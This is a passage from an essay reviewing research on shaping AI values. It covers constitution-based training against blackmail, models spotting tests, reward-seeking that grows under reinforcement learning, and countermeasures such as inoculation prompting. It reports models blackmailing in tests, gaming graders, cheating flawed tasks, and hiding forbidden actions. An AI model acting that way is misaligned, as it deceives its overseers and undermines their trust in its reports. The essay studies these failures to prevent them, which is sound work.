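Thousands of examples of the right action had only a small effect, while examples that included good reasons worked much better. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

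The team based these conversations on sections of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. Claude invented a user's problem, answered it, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section. Without that rewrite, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. Companies have trained models on documents of this kind for some years. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic published an earlier constitution in 2023, which drew on sources including the UN's human rights declaration and Apple's terms of service.

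It mattered more whether the improvement carried over to other situations, which Anthropic checked with an automated audit covering a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on advice improved the audit results, but training on test-like dilemmas did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had also become very good at recognising tests. It may have learned what a test looks like partly by practising on imitation tests, though this is a guess.

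The team also trained models on text other than conversations, including documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one experiment, they added about 12,000 stories in which characters showed good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm when criticised. These reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The team doesn't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

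These results support Millidge's main claim. Text with no reward attached changed the models' behaviour, even in situations the text never mentioned. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they hadn't simply memorised it. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that the trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as if they had learned a character's values without fully adopting them. This gap fits Byrnes's distinction, and it remained even in Opus 4.5.

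The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, mostly older and smaller ones. It is also in some tension with the same company's later *Interpretability team priorities update*, in which Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

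The two accounts are compatible, since the test-like dilemmas also generalised poorly. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of text carry over much better than others. Lindsey's statement is probably the better guide to what usually happens, because it draws on more experience and newer models.

### Whether reinforcement learning overrides inherited values

Values learned from text still have to persist through reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic training, and the other three were also trained on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three started ahead of the first and stayed ahead throughout, and combining the documents with reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning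 alone.

This was an easy test, because the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

Højmark and colleagues studied a harder case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). Reward-seeking means doing whatever will score well with the grader because it will score well. It can look just like wanting to help, since a helpful answer usually earns a good score. To separate the two, the team took versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from different points in one run of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then checked which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the one the grader would reward more often than earlier versions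 did.

The run left out safety training, so it shows what reinforcement learning does without safety training to counteract it. Ordinary training falls between the two experiments, with some training on values followed by a lot of practice at coding and other tasks. Lambert estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining, so motives have plenty of opportunity to change. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but nobody has published a controlled comparison for ordinary training.

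Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues for predicting which motives will spread during training. The framework divides the change in how common a trait is into the effects of separate training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because every task has a grader.

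A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose a model can approach a task either by working out what the grader wants or by using a habit specific to that kind of task. Let p be the share of attempts that use the first approach, N the number of kinds of task and T the total number of attempts. Thinking about the grader is the same skill everywhere, so it gets pT attempts of practice. Each specific habit gets only (1 − p)T/N. Thinking about the grader therefore gets more practice than any one habit when

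N > (1 − p) / p

If the model initially thinks about the grader once in 100 attempts, this takes about 100 kinds of task, rising to about 1,000 if it does so once in 1,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a more detailed toy model, where greater variety can make up for a lower starting rate of reward-seeking. Lambert estimates that current training uses roughly a million environments. Many are presumably close variants of one another, and skills transfer only partly between them, so the true variety is much lower. Even so, a low starting rate may not protect much against reward-seeking.

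The same argument applies to general good motives, such as trying to do what the user really wants. That motive also works on almost every task, so varied training should strengthen it too. This may help explain why Kutasov and colleagues' models improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests when some of the harmlessness exercises included tool descriptions and more varied instructions, even though the tools were never needed. Variety seems to favour whichever general motive earns the most reward, and a designer can influence which one that is.

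### What to train first, and what to mix in

Reinforcement can strengthen only what a system already does, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this applies to motives too. If a model never approaches a task out of concern for the user, no reward can favour that concern over an interest in the score. This is a good reason to teach values before reinforcement learning begins, as Anthropic does by training first on documents, then on conversations, and then with reinforcement learning. Anthropic has also reported that teaching a model its specification early improves how later alignment training generalises.

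An early start may not be enough, however. Suppose a model is helpful for its own sake in 99% of attempts and seeks reward in 1%, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each motive by its average reward. Then:

odds of helpfulness after n rounds = 99 × (reward for helpfulness / reward for reward-seeking)ⁿ

If 5% of tasks give full marks only to a model that cheats, the ratio is 0.95, and the two motives become equally common after about 90 rounds. If designers reduce such tasks to 0.5%, the motives become equally common after about 920 rounds. If they remove all such tasks, the original odds don't change. Real training is much messier, but the calculation shows how a small flaw in the rewards can erase a large initial advantage.

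It therefore makes sense to keep teaching values during reinforcement learning as well as before it. OpenAI tried this by adding a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, in realistic settings such as health and engineering. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power on more than 80% of over 50 tests of good behaviour. This is encouraging, though the approach depends on graders that can still recognise honesty once the model has learned what they reward.

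Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a larger family of motives that do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting as one countermeasure. Trainers tell a model that exploiting a flawed task is acceptable for the moment, so a model motivated to follow instructions can earn full reward without becoming inclined to break rules. The task remains flawed, but reward-seeking loses some of its advantage over motives the model learned from text.
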